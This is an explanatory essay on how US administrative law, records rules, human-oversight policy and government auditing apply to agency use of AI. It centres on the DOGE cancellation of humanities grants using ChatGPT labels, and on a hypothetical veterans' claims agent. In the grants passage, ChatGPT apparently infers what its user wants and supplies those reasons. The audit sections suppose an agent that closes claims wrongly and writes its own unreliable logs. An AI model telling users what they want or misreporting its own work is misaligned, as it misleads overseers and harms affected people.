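*Regulating by Robot*, by Coglianese and Lehr, argues that an agency can satisfy the courts by showing that an algorithm works, even if it cannot explain each output in ordinary terms. Coglianese's *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* (2026) restates the argument, saying that agencies must validate that a tool "performs as intended" and achieves objectives they can justify. If the tool also outperforms people, Coglianese thinks deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary.

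Courts have let agencies rely on computer models for decades. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit let EPA use one to set emission limits for coal-fired power plants, as long as "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer". Ascher and Lewis note that an agency relying on a model has to explain the model's assumptions and methods and defend any part that someone challenges. They would apply the same duty to language models, requiring an agency to explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used and how it checked the results.

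Coglianese accepts that validation has limits. ChatGPT will readily recommend lowering the national ozone standard from 70 parts per billion to 60, but EPA sets only one national standard per pollutant, so nobody can measure how often such recommendations are right. The agency would still have to compare the options and forecast their effects in the usual way. Coglianese also describes how DOGE staff used a language model to identify Veterans Affairs contracts that were not "directly supporting patient care". The tool flagged contracts for critical safety equipment, and the employee who wrote the code later said nobody should simply follow its output.

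Even for routine decisions, validating a model's accuracy doesn't rule out its use of a forbidden factor, which matters for Salem's argument. A model can be accurate on average partly because such a factor helps it predict the result. Suppose an agent agreed with experienced rating specialists 97 percent of the time partly because it used a veteran's ZIP code as a stand-in for race. The decisions would still be unlawful under *State Farm*, however accurate they were. And if the specialists whose decisions served as the benchmark had been biased, copying their bias would raise the agent's measured accuracy. An agency would need to test both how often the agent is right and whether irrelevant details change its answers.

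For work that no one has validated, Ascher suggests that an agency should not use a model's output if checking it would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one particular court decision, but checking that it is consistent with every relevant precedent would mean doing the research again. Summaries of public comments fall in between. Ascher proposes testing the software on comments from past rulemakings that staff have already analyzed, or checking its summary against a sample of comments that the agency considers significant. Omissions matter because a court can strike down a rule if the agency fails to answer significant comments.

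### Which records a court will see

*Overton Park* requires courts to review the full administrative record, not statements that officials prepare for the lawsuit. But the agency assembles the record and usually leaves out deliberative material, such as drafts and internal advice. Gavoor (2018) describes the University of California's challenge to a 2017 Homeland Security decision, in which the government filed only non-deliberative documents. The challengers said thousands of pages were missing, and a judge ordered the department to complete the record. The Supreme Court soon told the lower courts to deal with the government's threshold legal arguments first.

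An agency could argue that prompts and AI drafts are deliberative too. That is plausible for a prompt in which a lawyer explores arguments for and against a repeal. If officials relied on a table in which software had sorted 40,000 comments into support and opposition, and did not read the comments themselves, the argument is much less plausible because the table is the evidence they had before them.

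There is a little legal authority for including AI material in the administrative record. Young (2025), a federal judge in Massachusetts, granted the challengers' request on an item headed "AI Use" in *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*, issued in litigation over research grants cancelled by the National Institutes of Health. Young made the same ruling that day in a parallel case brought by several states. Both orders denied a request for metadata (background information about electronic files) but left the challengers free to seek it for claims outside the APA. The orders are a few lines long and do not explain the ruling on AI, so they offer other judges little guidance.

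The Federal Records Act requires agencies to make and preserve "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions, whether or not anybody sues. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued in August, explains that whether AI material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, including whether the agency relies on it in a decision, circulates it or saves it in an agency system. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a record.

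Under this approach, a prompt is probably a record if an employee saves it in an agency system and shares it with colleagues for official purposes, while search results that nobody acts on probably are not. An audit trail of an employee's queries may be a personal file if the employee keeps it only as a memory aid, but it becomes a record if the agency captures it for an investigation. Commercial models such as Gemini are not records unless the agency significantly modifies them, so the Act would not require an agency to preserve the version it used to draft a rule.

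Even if something is a record, the agency may not have to keep it for long. The National Archives allows agencies to destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, once the later record exists. A Transportation Department lawyer might reasonably put Gemini's first draft of an aviation rule in this category and delete it after revising it. That would destroy the best evidence of how much of the rule's reasoning came from Gemini.

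The guidance does not cover evidence for lawsuits. An agency that expects a legal challenge has a separate duty to preserve relevant material, and it should nearly always expect a challenge to a major rule. Private parties have little power to enforce the Records Act. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the D.C. Circuit held that private parties could challenge an agency's recordkeeping guidelines but could not sue to stop officials from destroying records in violation of those guidelines.

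The guidance also covers only people using AI for research, summaries, drafting, meeting notes and editing, not agents that make decisions by themselves. If an agent denied a veteran's claim, its output would presumably be a record because the department had acted on it. It is less clear whether each step the agent took to reach that decision would also be a record.

### The Model and System Dossier

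Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record whenever an agency adopts a new AI system that it will rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would be longer for systems with more serious consequences. Applied to an agent that decides hearing-loss claims, its nine parts might look like this:

| Part of the dossier | What Veterans Affairs would document |
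|---|---|
| Identity, scope and role | Whether the agent recommends or decides, and how often reviewers actually overrule it |
| Data | Which past claims trained it, and their known gaps |
| Performance | Error rates, including for different groups of veterans |
| Stress tests | How it handles unusual or deliberately misleading files, and what the department fixed |
| Monitoring | How staff will notice declining accuracy, and what triggers a review |
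| Explanations | What anyone can reconstruct about a single decision, and how reliable that is |
| Change log | Each update to the model or its data, and the reason for it |
| Responsibility | Who owns the system and who can authorize changes |
| Vendor terms | Audit rights, access to data and any trade-secret limits |

A court would review the agency's procedures rather than the model itself. It would check whether the agency had produced the dossier, done the testing and monitoring, and had independent auditors confirm that it met the required standards. If so, the court would presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable, which Caputo calls "deference to audit". An agency that had skipped these steps would face more skeptical review. A veteran could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the department's tests had missed, but a general claim that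 AI is untrustworthy would not be enough.

If a vendor claimed its data were secret, the court could let the challenger's experts see them under a protective order. If the system were unlawful, Caputo would often have the court order the agency to fix it without cancelling every decision the system had made, since many of those decisions might be correct. The court might still need to cancel them if the system had systematically denied benefits to people who qualified.

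Caputo also wants agencies to announce any update that substantially changes the outcomes, the factors that drive them or the effects on particular groups. That would include a vendor's update that made an agent give less weight to private doctors' opinions.

The main legal obstacle is that courts probably cannot impose this system themselves. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges not to add to the procedures the APA requires. A court can demand an adequate record and an explanation of a model that an agency relied on, which might yield some of the same documents. But it would need a statute or a binding regulation to require all nine parts and independent audits. Caputo suggests that the audits could be done by agencies' own audit units, GAO, inspectors general and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and acknowledges that the outside bodies would need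 more technical staff.

The dossier suits benefit claims better than rulemaking, because Gemini's advice on one aviation rule has no error rate to report. In rulemaking, the dossier would mainly identify the model and the responsible official, and the court would still have to examine the reasons for the rule.

It would also describe the system more fully than it describes any particular decision. A veteran who loses because the agent preferred one doctor's opinion needs to know why it rejected the other, and a low error rate does not explain that. Caputo recognizes that a model can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to what drove its decision. He would have explanations cite specific evidence, have someone check the citations against the file, and test the claimed reasons on similar cases. Checking citations would catch a letter that relied on a hearing test the veteran never took.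 The department would have to change the test score and run the claim again to catch a letter that cited a real test that did not affect the result.

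## Is a human signature enough?

An official's signature normally shows that someone with the necessary authority made a decision. Once software does most of the work, an official can sign thousands of decisions without considering any of them, and the signed pages will look the same as if the official had considered each one. White House policy calls for human oversight of important AI systems but lets agencies decide how much. In May 2026, a federal judge found that the official named on more than 1,400 letters cancelling humanities grants had not made the decision. Experiments suggest that even reviewers with the power to decide will miss many of an AI system's mistakes unless the agency designs the work to help them.

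### What White House policy requires

The main policy is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), a memorandum numbered M-25-21. OMB issued it on April 3, 2025, to replace a Biden administration memo. Its strictest rules apply to high-impact AI. The effects that count are "legal, material, binding, or significant" ones on areas such as civil liberties, credit, jobs, housing and access to critical government services. OMB presumes that deciding requests for critical federal benefits is high-impact, among other uses, so an AI agent that decided veterans' hearing-loss claims would almost certainly qualify.

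Under the memo, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. An agency could still argue that a system is not high-impact because a reviewer's judgment, rather than the software's output, was the principal basis for the decision.

Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and invite feedback. They must also ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. "When appropriate", they must give people affected by an AI-enabled decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency may use an appeal process it already has, so Veterans Affairs could cite the existing appeals for claimants.

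Neither requirement means that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, and the memo's definition of AI expressly includes fully autonomous systems. The only signature the memo specifically requires is on the impact assessment, and that signature could cover millions of later decisions. A named individual signs to accept the risk of using the system, after an independent reviewer inside the agency has commented.

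Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power. Each waiver must be recertified every year, reported to OMB within 30 days and summarized publicly. An agency that has lost staff could be tempted to use the second ground, claiming that reviewing cases by hand would halt its work.

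OMB's later memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, set conditions for buying large language models, but these concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality rather than human review. M-25-21 is an instruction to agencies, not a statute, so a veteran probably could not sue to enforce it if an AI system denied their claim.

### How DOGE cancelled the humanities grants

OMB issued M-25-21 on the same day that DOGE finished sending out the cancellation letters. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for work such as historical research, archives and museum exhibits. Congress gave the power to award its grants to a Senate-confirmed chairperson, who must normally wait for a recommendation from a council of private citizens. NEH almost never cancelled a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cases, in which the recipients had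 broken the terms of their grants.

Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* reconstructs the events of spring 2025 from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. In response, NEH staff rated the grants awarded under President Biden as high, medium, low or "not applicable" by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects.

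On March 12, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. Neither had worked in government before joining the Trump administration, and neither had experience managing grants. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH staff had rated "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

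The question was so broad that almost anything could qualify. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted to make its new exhibit "inclusive", for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a program for veterans and others in West Texas to discuss books about war. McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them.

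Fox copied the answers into his spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 carried a DEI label. DOGE cancelled most of the others simply because they dated from the Biden administration. Only about 40 Biden-era grants survived, many of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, received the lists, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales. On April 1, he emailed Fox that DOGE should let a project continue if its rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

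DOGE staff then wrote the letters and, with McDonald's permission, typed his name as the signature. Fox sent them from an address outside NEH's email system. One version said NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

### Why McDonald's name was not enough

Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several individual grant recipients sued. On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for them without a trial, holding that the mass cancellation violated the Constitution in two ways and that DOGE had no statutory authority to carry it out.

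The holding on authority is the most relevant to signatures. Congress had given NEH's grant-making power to the chairperson, and the executive orders that created DOGE allowed it only to advise agency heads. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon found that the documents overwhelmingly contradicted this and that his name on the letters was "simply a fig leaf". McDonald had conceded in writing that the decision belonged to DOGE, and he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones.

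McDonald noticed that some of the rationales were weak and said so. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that several did not identify anything related to DEI. He could see mistakes but had no power to correct them, which is a different problem from the common criticism of human oversight, that people trust computers too much. Fox and Cavanaugh had that power but did not use it, and the government could not point to a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. A rule that required only the responsible official's name on each letter would not have caught these problems.

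McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment. NEH grants support private speech, so the government could not cancel them because it disliked the views it associated with DEI, or because it associated the grants with the previous administration. The cancellations also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. For example, ChatGPT labeled a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans during Reconstruction, as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed, since the film was "focused on a singular race".

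McMahon did not rule on the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. Recent Supreme Court emergency orders had raised doubts about whether district courts could hear such claims over cancelled grants, and the plaintiffs could get the same relief without those claims. The opinion therefore does not establish whether a ChatGPT answer of fewer than 120 characters can count as an agency's reasoned explanation.

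She ordered the government to rescind the letters and barred it from using the cancellations as grounds to spend the money on something else. She did not order it to pay the grants immediately, because a claim for payment might belong in a different court.

### Who was responsible for ChatGPT's answers?

The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any labels that discriminated against particular viewpoints. McMahon compared this argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented citations in a brief. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and used the answers. She held that AI-generated classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" when the government adopts them as part of its official actions.

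This rule of attribution seems necessary for the Constitution to work, because without it an agency could avoid the ban on racial discrimination by asking a language model to make the racial distinctions. Fox did not understand how ChatGPT had reached its answers, but that did not help the government. He admitted that he had done nothing to keep ChatGPT from discriminating by race, and McMahon counted that against the government.

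But the rule did not make the cancellations valid. Although the labels were the government's own, the decision to cancel was not a lawful act of NEH, because the people who made it had no power over NEH's grants. An agency that uses an AI agent could face the same two problems. The government would be responsible for any discrimination in the AI's decisions, and the agency might still be unable to show that an official with authority had made them.

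### What the ruling leaves open

This case did not involve an autonomous system. People chose which grants to submit, copied ChatGPT's answers, overruled McDonald and sent the letters. McMahon's rule applies when the government "adopts" an AI system's classifications, and here she could identify the people who had adopted them.

Suppose NEH had instead given an AI agent access to its grant files and email, and the agent had picked the grants and sent the letters itself. The recipients could argue that NEH had adopted the agent's choices in advance by deploying it. McMahon's description of ChatGPT as the government's "chosen instrument" supports that argument. Courts would probably accept it for a constitutional claim, because rejecting it would give agencies more legal protection when they oversaw their decisions less closely.

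It is harder to predict how a court would rule on authority. DOGE would have lacked the power to cancel the grants even if Fox had read every application and not used ChatGPT. If McDonald had set up the agent himself, DOGE's lack of authority would no longer matter, and a court would have to decide whether he had used a tool or delegated the decision. The constitutional violations would remain if the agent chose which grants to cancel on the same grounds.

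The ruling may not last. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on July 6, 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government had argued that the dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. If the Second Circuit agrees, it could overturn the decision without discussing AI. Even if the ruling stands, a district court's opinion does not bind other judges.

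The plaintiffs also had better evidence than most people who challenge a federal decision. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or showed how anyone had chosen the grants. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to question officials. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that some messages were permanently lost because McDonald had set Signal, a private messaging app, to delete them after a few days. McMahon declined to impose sanctions for the deletion because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone intended to deprive them of evidence.

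With only the first 27 documents as evidence, the letters might have passed for the acting chairman's own decision. The evidence that they weren't came largely from what people had written to each other, especially McDonald's email. If an AI agent had made the choices, there might have been no such argument between officials to find.

### Do reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Most official reviewers have more power than McDonald had. Whether they would use it well depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly.

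Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors and count how many the doctors catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group saw the original advice, while the other saw advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The group given the planted errors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the other group, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All the physicians had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so training alone is unlikely to prevent such mistakes.

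The trial was small, and it compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better without AI. But because only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average loss.

Experienced reviewers are misled by wrong AI suggestions less often than inexperienced ones, but still too often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the right rating 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

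The way an agency sets up the work also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labeling task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong put less effort into checking and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. The DOGE tool that made housing officials justify their disagreement in writing, but not their agreement, created the same kind of incentive to agree. The study also found that people who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it.

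A more accurate system can make the reviewer's job harder, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested this with a task that resembled screening luggage. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A specialist who has just approved 200 correct decisions in a row may well look less carefully at the next one, although reading claim files is different from searching images.

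Evidence from public agencies is more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to computers, but it does not show that people catch errors, because they might defer too much to both.

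De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found more direct evidence in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A software fault had miscalculated some scores, and the researchers later compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information to compare it with, including what the caller had told them. Fox and Cavanaugh, by contrast, had only the short descriptions they had given to ChatGPT.

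### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that such policies do harm by relying on oversight that people are mostly unable to provide. He argued that they also do harm by making it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because the promise of human oversight reassures the public and shifts the blame for mistakes onto front-line staff.

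Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

M-25-21 requires some of this. Agencies must test the AI, compare its expected benefits with existing processes and have an independent colleague review the assessment. They must also train and assess its operators. But the memo does not require agencies to measure how many of the system's errors the operators catch, which is the evidence Green thinks matters most.

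The hotline study suggests that Green's first point is too sweeping. People can oversee software reasonably well if they have independent information and the authority to disagree. Some other designs have also worked.

One option is to use AI to decide where people should look. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most of the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that this arrangement found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. Dratsch's radiologists were also reading mammograms, so the contrast between the studies suggests that the design of the review matters at least as much as the reviewer's skill. However, a radiologist still looked at every scan in the Swedish trial, so the trial does not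 support letting software clear cases alone.

Another approach is to make the output easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced blind acceptance of the system's answers when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. For a hearing-loss claim, a link to the exact page of the medical opinion would probably help a specialist more than a fluent summary of why the claim failed.

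Agencies can also test reviewers during ordinary work. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Veterans Affairs could add files with known errors to a specialist's queue and remove them before any letter went out. This would keep reviewers alert and give the department a measured catch rate to show an auditor.

These results answer Green's doubts about whether oversight can work, but not the concern about false reassurance, because an agency can write "human review" in its impact assessment whether its reviewers catch 80 percent of errors or 10 percent.

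### 2.1 minutes per decision

Reviewers' time constrains all of these designs. Suppose an AI agent makes 4,000 decisions a day and an agency assigns 20 people to review them. Each reviewer would have to sign 200 decisions a day. With seven hours a day for reviewing, that leaves 2.1 minutes per decision, which might be enough to confirm a number in a rating table, but not to read two conflicting medical opinions and the records behind them.

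If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the same 20 people can complete 560 a day, or 14 percent of the total. Reviewing all 4,000 decisions would take 143 people. An agency that reviewed only denials would need fewer. If 1,200 of the 4,000 were denials, 20 reviewers could spend seven minutes on each, but nobody would check the approvals.

The agency could also choose which cases to review. Suppose 3 percent of the agent's decisions, or 120 a day, are wrong. Suppose too that reviewers catch one error in five when they hurry and four in five when they take 15 minutes, and that the 560 riskiest cases contain half of the errors. These rates are invented for illustration, but they show what is at stake:

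| How the 20 reviewers spend the day | Errors in the cases they review | Errors they catch | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 minutes on every decision | 120 | 24 | 96 |
| 15 minutes on 560 random decisions | 17 | 13 | 107 |
| 15 minutes on the 560 riskiest decisions | 60 | 48 | 72 |

On these assumptions, concentrating on risky cases catches twice as many errors as signing everything. The random sample catches the fewest, but it gives the agency its best estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If reviewers signed everything, they would miss most of the errors, and the agency would estimate an error rate of 0.6 percent when the true rate was 3 percent. A sensible agency would spend most of its reviewers' time on risky cases and the rest on a random sample. It would also need the sample to check whether it had identified the risky cases correctly.

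This arithmetic partly supports Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who in October 2026 called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". If keeping a human in the loop means that a person must properly consider every output, Rojas is right that many offices could not do it. According to Will, the safeguards Rojas wants instead also include a well-protected buffer zone between an agency's internal systems and the outside. Such safeguards would suit software that maintains computers, but for software that decides claims, the agency would also need to know how many decisions were wrong and whether its reviewers were finding them.

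The law requires less than any of this. *Arthrex* requires only that a superior officer be able to review a decision, and M-25-21 requires "suitable" oversight but sets no minimum review time, sample size or catch rate. An agency could choose any row of the table, call it human oversight and plausibly claim to comply.

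## What evidence do government auditors need, and does AI leave it?

Auditors do not have to accept an agency's claim that its human oversight works. GAO's Government Auditing Standards, usually called the Yellow Book, set out what evidence auditors need before they can reach a conclusion about a federal program. Performance audits check how well a program works, and those that began on or after December 15, 2025 fall under the latest edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024). That edition replaced the chapter on quality control and added guidance on financial audits, but GAO lists no changes to the rules on evidence. Those rules do not mention AI, though they do cover computer-generated information.

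### Sufficient and appropriate

Under the evidence section of the Yellow Book, GAO's *Requirements*, auditors need evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is sufficient when there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, meaning its relevance, validity and reliability. Relevant evidence has a logical connection to the question. Valid evidence represents what it is supposed to represent. Reliable evidence gives consistent results when someone tests it again, and other evidence supports it.

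Suppose Veterans Affairs lets an AI agent close disability claims when veterans do not answer a letter asking for more evidence. The agent's log for one claim contains the entry "no response received". The entry is relevant, and it is valid evidence that the agent found no reply in the folder it searched, but not that the veteran never replied, because the reply could be in another folder. If the agent searched the same file again and found a reply, the entry would also be unreliable.

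An agent might log hundreds of lines about each claim, but under the Yellow Book a large volume of evidence cannot make up for poor quality. The source of the evidence matters more. Auditors generally trust original documents more than copies, and direct observation more than secondhand information. They also give more weight to evidence from a knowledgeable, unbiased third party than to evidence from the managers they are auditing. The mailroom's scan of a veteran's letter would therefore outweigh the agent's note that no letter came.

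### Testing data from a computer

Auditors have to assess computer-processed data whether the agency provides it or they extract it themselves. They mainly assess whether the data is complete and accurate enough for the audit's purpose. They can test the agency's own checks, test the data directly, or look for corroborating evidence.

The auditors might first compare the number of closures in the claims agent's log with the number in the claims system. If the log lists 12,000 over six months and the system shows 12,300, the other 300 could be claims that employees closed or closures that the agent never logged. The auditors would then check a sample of log entries against the claim files to find false entries, and look for a sample of closed files in the log to find missing ones.

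Traditional checks work less well on data that an AI model produces by reading documents. If the agent reads a doctor's letter and records that a veteran's hearing loss began in 2009, the year will be in the right format and within a plausible range even if the letter gives no year. An auditor would have to compare the record with the letter to find the mistake.

GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, includes a plan to update its auditors' data reliability checks to cover AI-generated data. GAO rates its own work on data and infrastructure for AI as "foundational", the lowest of three maturity levels. The strategy requires staff who use AI in an audit to review the output, ground it in sources they can verify and disclose it. It also cautions that AI cannot replace first-hand evidence from site visits and interviews.

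### What "independently examined" means

An agency or vendor may advertise that an outside auditor has looked at its AI agent, but the amount of work the auditor did can vary widely. GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements* (GAGAS stands for generally accepted government auditing standards) distinguishes three kinds of attestation, in which an auditor reports on a specific subject or claim.

Suppose Veterans Affairs states that at least 98 percent of its agent's closures followed the department's regulations. In an examination, the auditor would gather enough evidence to give an opinion on whether the statement is fair in all important respects. The opinion provides "reasonable assurance", a high level of assurance but not a guarantee, and the same level as an audit of financial statements.

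In a review, the auditor does less work, provides only limited assurance, and reports whether the statement needs any significant correction. Under GAO's standards, a review does not include reporting on compliance with laws and regulations, so it would not suit this statement, but it could cover one about how many days the agent takes to close a claim.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor does only what the parties have specified. They might ask the auditor to compare 100 closures with the mailroom's records, and the auditor would report that 94 matched. The auditor would not give an opinion on whether 94 is good enough or whether the comparison was the right test. GAO's *Chapter 7* warns that neither of these lighter engagements involves enough work to develop a full audit finding or make the usual recommendations.

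A congressional committee that wants to know why an agent closed claims wrongly would therefore do better to ask for a performance audit or an examination. Most of GAO's published work on AI consists of performance audits.

### Who was supposed to be in charge?

Auditors also look at an agency's internal controls, meaning the arrangements managers use to prevent and catch mistakes. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, took effect with fiscal year 2026. The revision adds requirements on fraud, improper payments and information security, and emphasizes preventing problems more than finding them later.

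The Green Book applies to managers rather than auditors. Managers must assign responsibility for each key role, delegate only as much authority as the role needs, and document their system of controls. If the document assigning responsibility for closing claims lists only "automated processing", an auditor could report that as a deficiency without examining any claims.

Managers must also separate duties, as agencies do for payments, so that different people authorize, process, record and review a transaction. An agent that decides to close a claim, changes its status, writes the log and compiles the monthly accuracy report would perform all four duties. Where separating duties is impractical, the Green Book lets managers use other controls, such as having an employee outside the claims office take the monthly sample.

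This affects the quality of the evidence as well as the risk of error. The Yellow Book treats evidence as more reliable when the agency's controls over it are effective. If the agent is the only source for what it did and how well it did it, auditors will need much more corroboration.

### Taking one finding apart

A full audit finding has four elements: the criteria (what should have happened), the condition (what happened), the cause (why the two differ), and the effect (the consequence of that difference).

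Suppose the auditors establish that employees closed the extra 300 claims, leaving 12,000 that the agent closed. They draw a random sample of 200 of these claims and find that in 18 cases the mailroom had scanned a reply before the deadline. That is 9 percent, which suggests the agent wrongly closed about 1,080 claims. With a sample of this size, the true number is probably between 600 and 1,700.

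| Element | What the auditors would report | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The department may close a claim for lack of a response only if no reply arrived in time | Regulations and the agent's written instructions |
| Condition | The agent closed about 9 percent of the claims despite a timely reply | Claims system and mailroom scans |
| Cause | The agent did not search the folder that held some of the replies | Original instructions, permissions and model, and the files as they were at the time |
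| Effect | Some veterans lost benefits or waited longer for them | Decisions on the reopened claims |

The criteria are easy to support if the department wrote down what the agent was allowed to do. Auditors could also use OMB's M-25-21 as criteria for the agent's testing and oversight. The condition takes more work to support, but auditors can use the mailroom's records, which the agent did not create. The full effect will not be known until someone decides the reopened claims, since some of those veterans would have lost anyway, but the Yellow Book lets auditors report a potential effect.

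The cause is the hardest element to establish. The missing folder is one possibility, but the agent might have found the replies and not counted them because they contained no medical evidence. The vendor might also have updated the model in the third month. The closed claims could look the same under all three explanations, but each calls for a different remedy.

If a specialist had closed the claims, the auditors would ask why. They would use the Yellow Book's guidance to weigh the answer, for example by considering whether the specialist is biased and has direct knowledge. They could also compare it with the accounts of colleagues who had the same training. If the auditors asked the agent, its answer would not fit the Yellow Book's categories well, because it would be neither testimony from a person nor documentary evidence, a term GAO uses for information that already exists.

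It would be better to run the 18 claims again. If the agent wrongly closed nearly all of them with its original settings, and almost none once staff let it search the second folder, the auditors would have convincing evidence for the first explanation. They would need to repeat each run several times, because the same model can give different answers. They would also need the original model, its instructions and the contents of each file on the day the agent closed the claim.

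The department may no longer have all of these. A vendor can retire a model within a year or two, and an audit may start long after the events. The agent's working notes may also be gone, since guidance from the National Archives lets agencies destroy some "transitory" AI records as soon as they no longer need them.

Even then, the auditors could usually report a cause in management. Under the Yellow Book, the root cause of a failure can be a weak internal control. In an April 2026 audit of the Treasury Department, for example, GAO found that a DOGE employee had sent payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encrypting it or getting approval. GAO did not need to establish what the employee was thinking, because it attributed this to Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which had not put all the necessary controls in place.

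The equivalent cause for the claims agent might be that nobody had tested it on files with late-filed mail. That cause would support a useful recommendation, often the most important one. But it explains why the department failed to catch the fault, not why the agent made the mistake. The department could add the test, see the agent fail it and still not know what to fix.

Auditors sometimes cannot establish the cause of a human failure either. The Small Business Administration did not publish the AI inventories that federal law required from 2021 through 2024. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that agency officials could not fully explain the lapse to GAO, and cited missing documentation and staff turnover. The agency had compiled an internal inventory in 2024 but not released it.

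### GAO's questions for auditing AI

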